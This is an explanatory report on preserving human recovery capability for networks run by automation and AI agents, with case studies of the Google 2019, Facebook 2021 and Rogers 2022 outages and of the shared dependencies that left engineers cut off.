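# Keeping humans able to recover critical networks that AI operates

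## What people need in order to take back a failed network

Telephone carriers, internet providers and cloud companies run their networks largely through software, which monitors the equipment, changes its settings and fixes many faults before an engineer hears of them. Since 2025, operators have also begun handing parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to choose their own steps. When the software fails, or does damage while working as programmed, people have to reach the equipment, find the cause, stop the automation and get the network working again. Recovery capability means people's ability to do all of this. It is easy to lose without noticing because nobody needs it while the network is running normally.

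### Three planes and two ways in

A small carrier might have three routers, in the towns of Alder, Birch and Cedar, joined in a triangle by fibre. When a customer in Alder opens a page on a server in Cedar, Alder's router looks up the destination in its forwarding table and sends the packets down the Cedar fibre. The data plane carries this traffic. If a digger cuts that fibre, the routers exchange messages, find that Cedar is still reachable through Birch, and rewrite their tables. This is the control plane, which determines where traffic goes. If an engineer in Alder then logs in to the Cedar router to read its error log and change a setting, she is using the management plane, through which operators inspect and configure devices.

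*Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force, makes the same distinctions. It adds that the management plane seldom touches forwarding rules, but when it does, a single operation may set up all of them. A mistake there can therefore do a great deal of damage, and Google's records suggest that it often does. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) examined 103 of the company's postmortems, its written accounts of large failures. In nearly 70 of the failures, a planned operation such as an upgrade was under way on the network element that failed, though the operation was not always the cause. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) attributes at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations.

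The planes can fail separately. If the control software in Birch crashes, Birch's forwarding table may survive, and traffic can keep flowing along the last known routes until a link breaks and makes them wrong. Google designs its networks to behave this way, as Govindan and colleagues describe. It's also possible for nobody to be able to log in to anything while customers' traffic flows perfectly. This is worse, because no one finds out until they need to log in.

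The carrier needs two more systems to connect with the outside world. Through BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. DNS, the Domain Name System, turns names into numeric addresses; Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's study of a Canadian outage, compares a DNS server to an address book. If the carrier's BGP announcements vanish, its servers may still be running, but other networks have no route to them. If DNS fails, the routes exist but nobody can look up the addresses. Engineers' own tools also find machines by name, so a DNS failure can disrupt the repair as well as customers' service, as it did at Facebook in 2021.

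When the engineer in Alder logs in to Cedar over the same fibre that carries customers' traffic, she is using in-band access, which costs nothing extra but works only while the network does. Out-of-band access reaches the router through a separate network that should survive the failure of the main one, such as a line rented from another company and connected to the router's maintenance port. *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, issued in December 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with US, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand partner agencies, tells carriers to build a physically separate management network and accept management connections only from it. The agencies were worried about Chinese state-linked spies inside carriers' networks rather than outages, but the same separation also helps engineers reach routers during an outage.

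A separate control network can still fail. Google links its network controllers to its switches through an out-of-band network that should tolerate the loss of any one router. But Govindan and colleagues report three failures in which several of that network's routers went down together because of combinations of faulty hardware and operators' actions.

### Five parts of recovery capability

To repair a failed network, people need a way to reach the equipment, the authority to act on it, information about what happened, a working state to restore, and the skill to use all of these under pressure. Automation can take away any of the five without anyone deciding that it should.

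Engineers need a path, or working connection, into the failed network. Automation removes this path when a routine change to the main network cuts the links that engineers' sessions run over, or when a repair tool comes to need the network it is meant to repair in order to start. The second problem is a circular dependency. Liu and colleagues give the textbook example of a network that relies on a storage service that relies on the network.

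People need working passwords and permissions, and the authority to overrule the machine. For everyday logins, CISA recommends a central server with no link to the company's main identity store, plus local accounts on the devices for emergencies only. If every tool comes to depend on one identity service without anyone noticing, an outage of that service can lock everyone out. Safety software can also hinder recovery. In one outage that Liu and colleagues describe, a configuration rollout gradually left a large number of Google's switches unhealthy. When the switches stopped responding, the routing controllers treated this as a fault in the connection to them and stopped programming new routes. This safeguard kept the old routes in place to avoid steering all the traffic onto the few switches still responding. But engineers normally move traffic off a switch before they reboot it. With routing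 frozen, they had to find an emergency override to reboot switches that were still in service.

People need logs, measurements and a record of recent changes. Monitoring software often runs on the network it monitors. Govindan and colleagues describe a failure of one data-centre network's entire control plane in which operators took a long time to find the cause because both sets of monitoring collectors were inside the failed network. Automation can create this dependence by placing monitoring programs wherever there is room. It also makes so many changes that the important one is hard to identify, and Google's operators have several times investigated the wrong anomaly first.

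People also need an earlier state of the network that is known to work, so they can roll back to it. Rollback is harder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues found that Google's average data-centre network underwent a hardware repair every 35 minutes, in addition to software upgrades. With so many changes, it is not always obvious what to roll back, and rollback is no use if an outage wipes out data or blocks access to the system.

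The reference copy can also be wrong. CISA advises carriers to store configurations centrally, push them out to devices and never trust a device's own copy. This is sound advice against an intruder who has tampered with a router, but it also lets an error in the central copy spread to many devices. A bug at Google once altered the central models of all the company's data-centre networks at the same time. Automation compared the real networks with the faulty models, found differences everywhere and started a huge number of operations to make the networks match the models. Software that limits how many changes can run at once held back most of these operations and raised an alarm about the backlog.

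Skill is the hardest of the five to measure. About 80% of the failures that Govindan and colleagues studied lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. When people fixed a failure in under ten minutes, either the cause was obvious or an operator had the experience to recognise it. Engineers get no practice on the faults that software clears, so successful automation leaves them with less experience. Emergency tools have a similar problem. Google keeps separate "break-glass" tools for outages that disable the normal ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rare use makes bugs in these tools more likely to show up when someone needs them. Their remedy is to test the tools regularly at small scale and to build them from the same code as the everyday ones.

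### Shared fate

A backup helps only if it still works when the main system fails. Two systems have a shared fate when they fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a power supply, a login server or a piece of buggy software. Even a small chance of shared failure can make losing both systems much more likely than if they failed independently.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The main path to a router is down with probability 0.001, and the backup with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both are down with probability

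0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Now suppose that 10% of main-path failures also take out the backup. In the other 90% the backup still has its usual 1% chance of being down. The probability that both are down becomes

0.001 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about 0.00011, some eleven times higher. Read as shares of a year, this is the difference between about five minutes with no way in and nearly an hour.

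| Case | Probability that both paths are down | Minutes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.00001 | 5 |
| 10% of main-path failures take out the backup | 0.000109 | 57 |
| The same 10%, but the backup never fails on its own | 0.0001 | 53 |
| 1% of main-path failures take out the backup | 0.00002 | 10 |

Buying a better backup barely helps. A backup that never failed by itself would prevent about four minutes of downtime a year, while cutting the share of main-path failures that also take down the backup from 10% to 1% would prevent more than three quarters of an hour. When a repair crew finds the main path down, the chance that the backup is down too is 1% if failures are independent and nearly 11% with the shared cause.

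The 10% figure is made up, but real networks have this problem. Google runs several copies of each important control program so that one can fail safely, but Govindan and colleagues write that simultaneous failures of all the copies are "not uncommon". Extra copies protect well against a machine failure, but less well against a bad instruction that goes to every copy.

### Scripts, closed loops and agents

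Suppose the carrier wants to keep the delay between Alder and Cedar under 15 milliseconds. An engineer could write a script, a fixed list of commands that moves traffic onto the Birch route, and run it when customers complain. She could set up a closed loop, which measures the delay every few seconds, moves the traffic when it exceeds 15 milliseconds, and checks whether that worked, without waiting for her. Or she could give the goal to an AI agent. The agent might read the measurements and the open repair tickets, query a controller, and then take an action no one has specified in advance, such as rerouting traffic, changing a setting in Cedar or restarting something in Birch.

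A person can usually trace a script's failure by reading the script. Govindan and colleagues describe one that Google used to upgrade control software, which took links out of service and brought them back in a carefully chosen order. Engineers had since introduced a new way of bundling links that needed a slightly different order, but the script still used the old one. When it finished, the BGP sessions did not come back up, and the data centre was cut off from both of Google's long-distance networks.

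Closed loops can also cause trouble because they run unattended alongside other closed loops. Liu and colleagues describe a failure that began with a human error in a floor plan. One program was correcting the recorded locations of some switches by deleting their entries and adding them back. A second program, which brought the network into line with the records, ran between the two steps, found the switches missing and decommissioned a large number of them while they were carrying live traffic. The monitoring system then removed its own probes from the machines under those switches, and so measured no packet loss. Limiting the rate of changes would not have stopped the failure, because the health signal that the limiter relied on was also gone. Each program did what it was built to do, following rules that people had written. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski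 (2026) distinguish most earlier automation, in which people designed the reasoning, from AI-driven systems, which act on patterns learned from data.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, traces the ambition to build networks that run themselves to earlier work by Kephart and Chess on systems that configure and repair themselves. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an alliance of mobile operators, distinguishes agents from closed loops that follow predefined rules in a limited domain. It describes agents as weighing the context, planning, acting towards a goal and adapting over time. Agents change three things for anyone who may have to step in.

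An AI agent's actions are harder to predict. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose measuring predictability by running an agent several times on the same task, taking the share p of runs that succeed, and computing (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because people know what to expect. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. They also measure whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order each time, which matters to an engineer who has to undo them. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested the models on general benchmarks rather than network operations, and stronger models have come out since, so the result doesn't predict how agents will perform on networks,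 but it is a reason to test them there.

An agent also speeds up diagnosis and the choice of remedy. These steps used to wait for a person, who therefore had a chance to object. An agent moves traffic no faster than a closed loop does, and NGMN expects the fast radio adjustments to stay with conventional software while agents work on slower, harder decisions. An agent's actions are also more varied, because it can use any tool within its permissions, possibly across several parts of the network at once.

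Most of the public evidence about failed networks predates agents and comes from outages caused by people, scripts and closed loops. It is still relevant to agents because, as NGMN expects, they will mostly call the existing loops, controllers and scripts as tools instead of replacing them. If an agent pushes a bad setting to Cedar, it cuts off the same login session that a careless engineer would. Similarly, if the login server can be reached only through the failed network, the repair crew can't log in, regardless of who or what caused the failure.

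Google's percentages describe its own engineers and older automation, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an agent will err, or how badly. The old outages also do not show how to overrule software that makes its own plans. NGMN, whose industry is mostly at Level 2 or 3 on a 0-to-5 scale of network autonomy, lists this among the open gaps. It says existing frameworks do not adequately cover how engineers should check, tune or override an agent's decisions while it is running.

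## Google 2019 and Facebook 2021: engineers cut off from the network they had to repair

On 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance software shut down the programs that direct network traffic in several of the company's locations at once. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. Neither company reported that AI or an attacker was involved. Both had backup plans and experienced engineers but still needed hours to recover, partly because the failures had also damaged the tools and connections the engineers needed for the repair.

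### How Google's automation switched off the network's controllers

Google splits the machines at each location into several clusters. Each cluster has its own copy of the cluster management software, which starts, stops and moves programs, or "jobs". The network's control plane is a set of jobs spread over several clusters so that the loss of one cluster manager does not reduce capacity. Before maintenance such as work on the power supply, the software clears the affected machines by moving each job elsewhere or stopping it until the work is over, depending on the job's label.

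Google Cloud's incident report (2019) traces the outage to two wrong settings and a bug. The network control jobs were set to stop during maintenance, and the cluster managers that ran them were eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. These settings were normally harmless, but a bug in the program that launches maintenance let it stop several clusters at once, even in different places. As a result, maintenance at one location stopped the control jobs for several locations.

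| Pacific time | What happened | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance begins at one location; the automation stops control jobs there and elsewhere | 0 |
| 11:47–11:49 | Engineers get the alert; users begin to notice | 2–4 |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the automation | 76 |
| 14:03 | A rebuilt configuration starts to go out | 138 |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return | 214 |
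| 16:10 | Full service resumes | 265 |

Traffic kept flowing after 11:45 because Google builds its network to "fail static", or keep sending traffic along the last known routes when the control plane disappears. Google Cloud says this grace period lasted "several minutes", but also that users were first affected between two and four minutes after the start. Its packet-loss figures begin at 11:38, before the maintenance event had supposedly started, so the exact length is uncertain. Then the BGP routes between some of the affected locations disappeared. The regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, as Sloss reported in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (2019), Google's first public explanation.

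The alert reached engineers about two minutes after the problem began, when the grace period was already running out. The old routes would have had to stay in place for more than four hours to hide this outage from customers completely. The longer they stay in place, the more likely it is that a broken fibre will make them wrong.

### Repair tools stuck in the same traffic jam

The remaining network now had to carry all the traffic to and from the affected regions. Google's systems dropped bulky traffic first to protect small flows that can't tolerate delay, which kept the disruption modest for most users. Sloss reported that YouTube lost 2.5% of its views for an hour and that about 1% of active Gmail users had trouble. Customers with machines in the affected regions had much worse problems. Virtual machines in four regions were unreachable, and in one western US region 96% of requests to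 Google's storage service failed.

The engineers' own tools used the same links. Google Cloud blames the slow diagnosis on "failure of tools competing over use of the now-congested network". Under its backup plans, some engineers travelled to secure facilities built to withstand catastrophic failures and others lowered the priority of less important traffic to make room, but both measures took time. The damage to the tools also made it hard to tell customers what was happening. The first entry in the public incident log is from 12:53, more than an hour after the incident began, and Google did not say there that it believed it had found the cause until 13:45.

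An obvious remedy is to give repair traffic priority. In a WIRED story that MacSurfer reposted, Alex Henthorn-Iwane of the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes said operators hesitate to do this because management tools can generate a great deal of traffic, and one that malfunctions while it has top priority can fill the network by itself. Operators can limit this danger by giving priority only to a small set of essential tools. Facebook's parent company, Meta, does something like this today. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes four classes of traffic on Meta's long-distance network, with a top class for essential infrastructure traffic that always goes first. Priority helps when a network is congested, as Google's was, but not when it has no working links.

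### Stopping the machine was the quicker part

After finding the cause, the engineers halted the automation at 13:01. The network stayed broken for another 189 minutes, or 71% of the outage.

An instruction had stopped every copy of the control plane in several locations, including the spares, and the configuration data for those locations was lost. This delayed the recovery because engineers had to rebuild and redistribute the data before the controllers could work.

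Recovery took longer for some of Google's VPN gateways, which connect customers' private networks to the cloud, because their control software had entered a fail-safe state to protect working gateways from possibly incorrect changes. Engineers had to intervene in three regions to take the software out of that state, and the gateways there recovered at 16:30, twenty minutes after the official end of the outage. Another service, which manages customers' programming interfaces, kept failing to process half of its configuration updates until the Tuesday.

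Google promised repairs for nearly every step of this. It would turn the maintenance automation back on only with safeguards against stopping jobs in several locations at once. The cluster managers would reject such requests regardless of their origin. Each location's control plane would store its configuration so that the configuration survived a complete stop, which Google expected to shorten recovery "by an order of magnitude". If that means cutting the 189 minutes to a tenth, this change alone would have shortened the outage from 265 minutes to about 95. The network would also run for longer on its last known routes. WIRED reported that Google had already made this change, but didn't give the new limit. Google was vaguer about its emergency tools, which it promised to review, update and test.

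Of these repairs, the one in the cluster managers applies best to networks that AI agents run. Google put the limit in the software that carries out requests, so it constrains a buggy scheduler and an overconfident agent alike, without anyone having to predict what either will do. Storing the configuration matters just as much, because people who can stop an agent instantly may still need hours to recover if it has destroyed the state they need to restore.

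### Facebook: a capacity check that took down the backbone

Facebook joins its data centres with a private long-distance network called the backbone. The large data centres store the data and do most of the computing. Smaller sites closer to users pass requests to them over the backbone and answer DNS queries. Engineers regularly take parts of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. Facebook explained the next day that during one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down all its connections. Facebook had a tool that audited commands to prevent such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

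How a capacity check could do this is still unclear. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a Facebook spokesman, when asked about the audit tool, said the company had nothing to add. A year later Francois Richard of Meta gave a conference talk whose title suggests an answer, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Draining a router means moving traffic off it before working on it.

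Draining is routine and can add capacity. Iqbal and colleagues describe the backbone as eight parallel networks that originally split traffic equally. Suppose seven of them can each carry 5 units and a damaged one only 3. Equal shares limit the total to 8 × 3 = 24 units, because anything more would overload the damaged network. Draining that network raises the limit to 7 × 5 = 35, while draining all eight reduces it to zero. Meta designed the networks so that failures and updates could be confined to one of them. If they were already separate in 2021, the separation did not protect against a mistake that reached every router.

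Outside experts harshly criticized the audit tool. Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such consequences and called Facebook negligent. Two paragraphs in a company blog post are thin evidence of negligence, but Cohen was right that a tool with a bug needed a second safeguard. One possible safeguard is a limit on how many operations can run within a group of devices. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a scheduler that applies such a limit while handling more than a million network operations a year. The scheduler also simulates whether the remaining capacity would still exceed demand. Software can enforce the limit by counting the routers a command would affect, without interpreting the command.

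Such caps have weak points too. Large planned migrations may need looser limits than routine upgrades, as Subraveti notes, so somebody has to decide when to relax them. The caps also cover only operations that pass through the scheduler. Before all teams used it, people at the operator in that talk accidentally decommissioned live circuits. An engineer might not think to schedule a command that only measures capacity, as Facebook's was supposed to do.

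### The safeguard that removed Facebook from the internet

The smaller sites were still running, but they could no longer reach any data centre. Facebook had programmed their DNS servers to withdraw their BGP announcements in this situation, since it normally means the site has a bad connection. The rule makes sense when one site fails, because queries then go to the other sites. On 4 October every site lost contact at the same time, so they all withdrew their announcements, and nobody outside could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working.

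Public routing data gives the times that Facebook left out. ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) collects observations by the internet company Cloudflare and by RIPE, the European address registry. Cloudflare saw a burst of route withdrawals at about 15:40 UTC. The last routes to one of Facebook's main DNS servers were gone by 15:53:47. Other networks keep copies of DNS answers, which can cover a short interruption, but Facebook had set its answers to expire quickly. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* points out that this made the names vanish almost at once. Longer-lived copies would not have helped Facebook's customers, who could have found the service's address but still couldn't have used the service.

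Ohta (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, a discussion among network operators on the NANOG mailing list, called the automatic withdrawal bad engineering. A site acting alone can't tell whether the fault is its own or affects every site. A central program could count the healthy sites and forbid the last few to withdraw, but the sites would need a working network to consult it. A simpler option is to have some servers keep announcing themselves whatever happens, as Google does with its routes. A few users would then reach a dead site when the fault really is local, but that seems a small harm compared with losing every DNS server at once. This option would not have repaired the backbone, however.

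### Why the other way in was down too

Facebook's engineers could no longer reach the data centres by their normal connections, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. An out-of-band network exists for this situation, but Facebook reported that its "primary and out-of-band network access was down" and did not explain why the out-of-band network had failed.

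Other operators started guessing what had gone wrong within hours, and their guesses are useful, though none of them claimed inside knowledge. Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, asked whether the loss of DNS had broken the out-of-band access as well. On another list, George Metz guessed that staff didn't have the numeric addresses of the out-of-band equipment and had relied on DNS for them. If so, the remedy is cheap. Hoppe (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, replied to Metz that anyone who depends on DNS for out-of-band access needs separate DNS servers for it. A printed list of addresses would also work.

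Others suspected the cabling. Hauke Lampe's "speculative guess" was that Facebook had out-of-band links only to a few outward-facing routers in each data centre, because linking every rack would cost too much, and that the outage had cut the paths from those routers to everything else. Nussbacher objected that a true out-of-band link, such as a modem attached to a router, doesn't depend on the company's own routes. Beecher (2021) likewise wrote in that thread that a network with any dependence on the main one does not count as out-of-band. Sinn and a co-author, in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, thought it most likely that the out-of-band network connected equipment inside each data centre, and that the loss of the backbone had isolated it there.

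The login system is a third possible cause. Petach (2021), also writing on the NANOG list, described a hypothetical company that checks a digital certificate before it lets any laptop onto its network. When the network fails, the laptops can't reach the servers that verify certificates, so they get only guest access, which doesn't include the out-of-band network. Door-card readers that rely on the same check also fail. Petach stressed that he knew nothing about the actual incident.

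Facebook published nothing that settles which of these explanations is right, or whether several are. ThousandEyes concluded that the company seemed to have no out-of-band access, which contradicts Facebook's wording. Neglect alone is also an unlikely explanation, although Sinn and a co-author note that many companies build out-of-band networks from old equipment and discover faults only when they need the connection. If each of ten data centres had its own out-of-band link, and each link was broken 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, the probability of all ten being broken at once would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the access was down everywhere, as Facebook's statement suggests, something common to all the sites must have failed.

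### Was the security worth the delay?

With no remote access left, Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to debug the routers on site. Facebook explained that these buildings are hard to get into and that the hardware inside is difficult to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time. On the NANOG list, av (2021) passed on a rumour that the outage had disabled the door locks, but Facebook's account mentions strict procedures and no broken locks.

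The company defended the delay, arguing that much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It didn't say how much of the roughly six-hour outage was spent getting people in, so outsiders can't properly check this claim, but a rough calculation supports it. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate of about $60 million in losses, or some $10 million an hour. If the security measures added two hours, and an outage like this happens once in ten years (both figures are invented), the delay costs Facebook an average of $2 million a year. An intruder with physical control of its routers could easily do more harm than that. The calculation leaves out other people's losses, such as those of the many outside the United States who use WhatsApp in place of text messages.

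The argument is weaker as a defence of the whole recovery. Engineers needed physical access only because both remote routes had failed, and Facebook never claimed that security required those routes to fail together. Separation can serve both security and recovery, as with the separate management network that CISA recommends, and so can limits on commands. Johnny Young, a former IBM security specialist, told Communications of the ACM that Facebook's explanation, taken at face value, meant an intruder could have taken down the entire network with one command.

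No design fully removes the conflict between security and emergency access. Petach recommends an emergency network that works without DNS or any central login server, a binder of printed addresses, and a local account on every router for emergencies only. He concedes that attackers will target that account, so he wants every command logged and any use of it watched closely. Google has to make the same trade-off in its rules for emergency access.

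### Turning everything back on

After restoring the backbone, engineers brought the load back in stages. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all the traffic could have endangered everything from the electrical systems to the caches, the fast temporary stores that handle most requests in place of the databases. Outside observers saw BGP activity resume at about 21:00 UTC, and the name facebook.com worked again at 21:20.

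Facebook credits its "storm" drills with preventing any further collapse. In these drills, the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test how the rest performs. It also had real emergencies to learn from. *Maelstrom* (2018) describes the system that Facebook uses to move traffic out of a data centre during a disaster. The system had helped the company through more than 100 disasters in four years, including one in which fibre cuts removed 85% of the backbone capacity to a data centre.

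But Facebook had never run a storm that took down the global backbone, and the drills it did run could not easily have exposed its most important weakness. When a drill takes one region offline, engineers still have DNS, their tools and a working network everywhere else. They get good practice at shifting and restoring load, which went well in the 2021 recovery, but no practice at reaching equipment when every normal connection has gone.

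A later incident at Meta suggests the company did learn from this. In an incident Meta dates to March 2025, a faulty update made the program that schedules jobs in one data centre stop jobs that should have kept running. One of them was a data store that the scheduler itself needed, so the scheduler went down too and engineers couldn't undo the update in the normal way. This was close to what happened at Google in 2019, but it ended much better. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) explain in *(Almost) Fail & Tell* that Meta had released the update in stages, so only one data centre was affected and engineers could send its users elsewhere. They then restarted the scheduler with a separate set of recovery tools that works without it. Meta already had software to look for circular dependencies, but this one had still formed.

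### What the backups depended on

Both companies had planned for failure, but much of what they had prepared depended on the thing that failed. Google's spare copies of the control plane could all be stopped by the same kind of maintenance request, and their configuration was lost with them. Its debugging tools needed capacity on the network they were supposed to help repair. Facebook's DNS servers checked their own health by testing their connection to the data centres. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that losing the backbone also caused a DNS outage. Facebook's out-of-band access was down at the same time as the backbone, which suggests some shared dependence, though the company never identified it. The audit tool is an exception, since it failed because of a bug.

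An AI agent assigned to repair an outage like these would be as stuck as the engineers were if it ran in the data centres that had been cut off, or worked through tools that find machines by DNS. An operator that plans to rely on an agent in an emergency has to give it a way in that does not depend on the failed network, and has to keep a separate one for the people who may need to overrule it. Neither outage shows how often an AI agent would issue a command as destructive as Facebook's.

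## Rogers 2022: a management network that failed with the network it managed

Facebook never explained why its out-of-band access failed in 2021, but the cause of a similar failure at Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest carriers, is public. Rogers's engineers made repairs over a management network that depended on the same core network that carried customers' traffic. When that core crashed on 8 July 2022, the engineers lost their remote access, and more than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone and internet service for about 26 hours.

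The fullest account is Xona Partners' independent study for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. Xona questioned Rogers's technical staff and managers over several rounds. Many passages of the published text are blacked out, including the names of the router makers and much of the timeline. People made the mistake that caused the outage, and the automation involved was a scoring formula that rated their change as safe. The study does not attribute any part of the outage to AI.

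### A deleted filter

Rogers's wireless and wireline networks shared one core, a group of large routers that all traffic had to cross. Distribution routers connected this core to the parts of the network nearer to customers. In the weeks before the outage, Rogers was upgrading the core in seven phases, and the first five went well. The sixth changed how the distribution routers passed on the addresses of certain DNS servers, and staff deleted a filter while cleaning up the configuration files.

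Routers inside a company's network usually exchange routes through a different protocol from BGP. Rogers used OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), in which each router holds a map of the network in memory. The map stays small as long as it contains mainly the company's own routes, but BGP brings in hundreds of thousands of routes covering the whole internet. The filter let only selected addresses pass from BGP into OSPF. Rogers's standard configuration let everything through if there was no filter, so deleting the filter released the full list of routes into the core. If the configuration had blocked everything by default, the same mistake might have cut off some DNS servers, which is serious, but it would not have flooded the core.

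Rogers made the change on the first distribution router at 4:43 a.m. The core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 the flood had exceeded the memory of every core router. The change had affected only three distribution routers, according to a letter from Rogers to regulators quoted by The Stack, a technology news site.

The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept. Xona Partners concluded that such a limit could have prevented the outage, and that leaving it out was an oversight, since carriers had adopted limits after earlier mistakes of the same kind. According to RCR Wireless, Rogers's technology chief, Ron McKenzie, instead emphasised to a parliamentary committee that equipment from different vendors had reacted unpredictably because each vendor implements the standards in its own way. Xona Partners accepted that the two makes of router behaved differently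 by default, but pointed out that many carriers use the same pairing without trouble and that good instructions for it exist. Engineers on such a network do need to know both makes well.

### How the change came to be rated "Low"

Rogers scored the risk of each planned change with an algorithm that lowered the score for earlier successes. It rated the start of the upgrade "High" and later phases "Medium". By the sixth phase the rating had fallen to "Low", so staff did not have to give the change extra scrutiny, get approval from more senior people or test it in a laboratory. Rogers also audited the details of configuration changes but missed the error.

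Five successful phases are weak evidence of safety. If every phase had a one-in-ten chance of bringing down the core (an invented figure), all five would still go well 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The phases also differed from one another, so success in one was little evidence that the next would succeed. Even a long run of successes could show only that failure was unlikely, and an unlikely failure can still do enormous harm when the change affects the routes entering a national core.

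A record of successful changes can justify lighter review of similar ones. Reviewers have limited time, and if every small change needs a senior signature, people will start signing without reading. A carrier that has successfully replaced the same part on 500 identical routers has good reason to check the next replacement less strictly. Rogers's algorithm wrongly lowered the risk rating of one kind of change because a different kind had gone well. The company has since written a new algorithm, which puts sensitive changes in a "restricted" class with stricter audits and approvals. Xona Partners judged that the new algorithm would have rated the change that caused the outage "High", but cautioned that only use would show how well such a complex algorithm works.

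The missing checks might not have caught the mistake. A senior engineer might have asked what would happen without the filter, but a laboratory test would have revealed the flood only if the test routers carried something like the full list of internet routes. Xona Partners stressed that a live network is hard to copy in a laboratory.

An operator that gives an AI agent more freedom after every successful task would repeat Rogers's reasoning. If an agent has restarted servers flawlessly for a month, that is a reason to let it do so on its own, but not to let it edit routing filters.

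### Fourteen hours to find the cause

With the core down, remote staff could not get into the management network. The network operations centre, where Rogers monitors and manages its equipment, had no backup link from another carrier, and neither did other important sites, so Rogers had to send people to the routers.

Calling those people was difficult because most of them used Rogers for their mobile phones and home internet. Rogers correctly put the incident in its most serious class, which calls for a fully staffed "war room", but it could not easily tell staff to come in. The incident manager started a conference call 47 minutes after the filter was deleted. Staff took more than two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours passed before Rogers sent out SIM cards from other carriers so that people at remote sites could talk to the war room.

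A backup SIM card costs almost nothing compared with a day-long national outage, but engineers must have it before the outage starts, and it must use a network that will still be working. Xona Partners reports that the affected customers included other telecom companies that used Rogers's wireless network to communicate and to run their own networks. A backup SIM from Rogers would not have helped their staff that day.

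The lack of connections also delayed warnings to others. Nearly four hours after the outage began, Rogers notified the companies that route emergency calls and explained that its operations centre had been cut off until then. Pelmorex, which distributes Canada's public emergency alerts, learned of the outage from the news and contacted Rogers itself. Xona Partners criticised Rogers, noting that such a warning does not have to come from the operations centre, so anyone with a working phone could have given it.

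Engineers could not at first read the failed routers' error logs, and it took them about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes during the same maintenance window, and the incident team suspected two of them. According to heise online's *Network management for dummies*, they started by undoing one that had nothing to do with the crash. The engineers understandably concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. The router makers' experts, who might have looked beyond the core routers, were not actively involved in the early stages.

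This problem gets worse as the number of changes grows. If engineers have no clues and undo one night's changes in random order, they will undo an average of 0.5 wrong changes before the right one when there are two candidates, and 4.5 when there are ten. Each attempt may require a site visit if remote access is down. AI agents that make many more changes per night than people do would give engineers more candidates to check, so engineers must be able to read a record of what the agents changed, and when, during an outage.

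Diagnosis took more than half of the outage at Rogers, whereas at Google in 2019 rebuilding took longer than diagnosis. Once the Rogers engineers knew what was wrong, they restored the network methodically, starting with the central and eastern regions. They limited how fast phones could register, because millions of them reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021. It strengthened its mobile network afterward but did not fully extend the improvements to the shared core.

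### What Rogers has repaired

Xona Partners finished its report in December 2023, about 17 months after the outage. By then, Rogers had completed most of the repairs relevant to recovery. The CRTC published a summary in July 2024 and a redacted version of the full report that November.

| Weakness in July 2022 | Repair | Status in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Management network depended on the core | Separate management network | In place |
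| No outside links to the operations centre and other key sites | Connections from other internet providers | In place; satellite links under study |
| Staff phones used the failed network | Other carriers' SIM cards for all incident and crisis teams | In place |
| Core routers accepted unlimited routes | Overload limits on core and distribution routers | In place |
| Past success lowered the risk score | New scoring algorithm | In place, but unproven |
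| No automatic rollback | Core routers return to their old settings after a failed change | Partial |
| Wireless and wireline shared one core | Two separate cores | Unfinished |

The new management network has its own core, distribution and access layers. That makes it independent of customers' traffic, but a bad change could still bring it down, like any other network. At some locations, Rogers therefore also buys connections from other providers that lead straight to the equipment's console ports.

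A router can be set to roll back to its previous configuration automatically if the engineer who changed it loses contact before confirming the change. Rogers had not set this up before the outage and was still investigating it when the report was written. Xona Partners thought it unclear whether this would have helped with the distribution routers in 2022. The core started failing within two minutes, so a ten-minute timer, for example, would have restored the filter only after the damage had begun. It would still have stopped the flood without anyone having to find the cause.

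Rogers also ran new "tabletop" drills, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency. Xona Partners recommended going further, and Rogers's history supports this, because none of its drills before 2022 had revealed that the operations centre had no backup link or that staff had no other way to phone each other. Tabletop drills can miss such problems because an engineer can say she would log in to the router without anyone checking whether she could.

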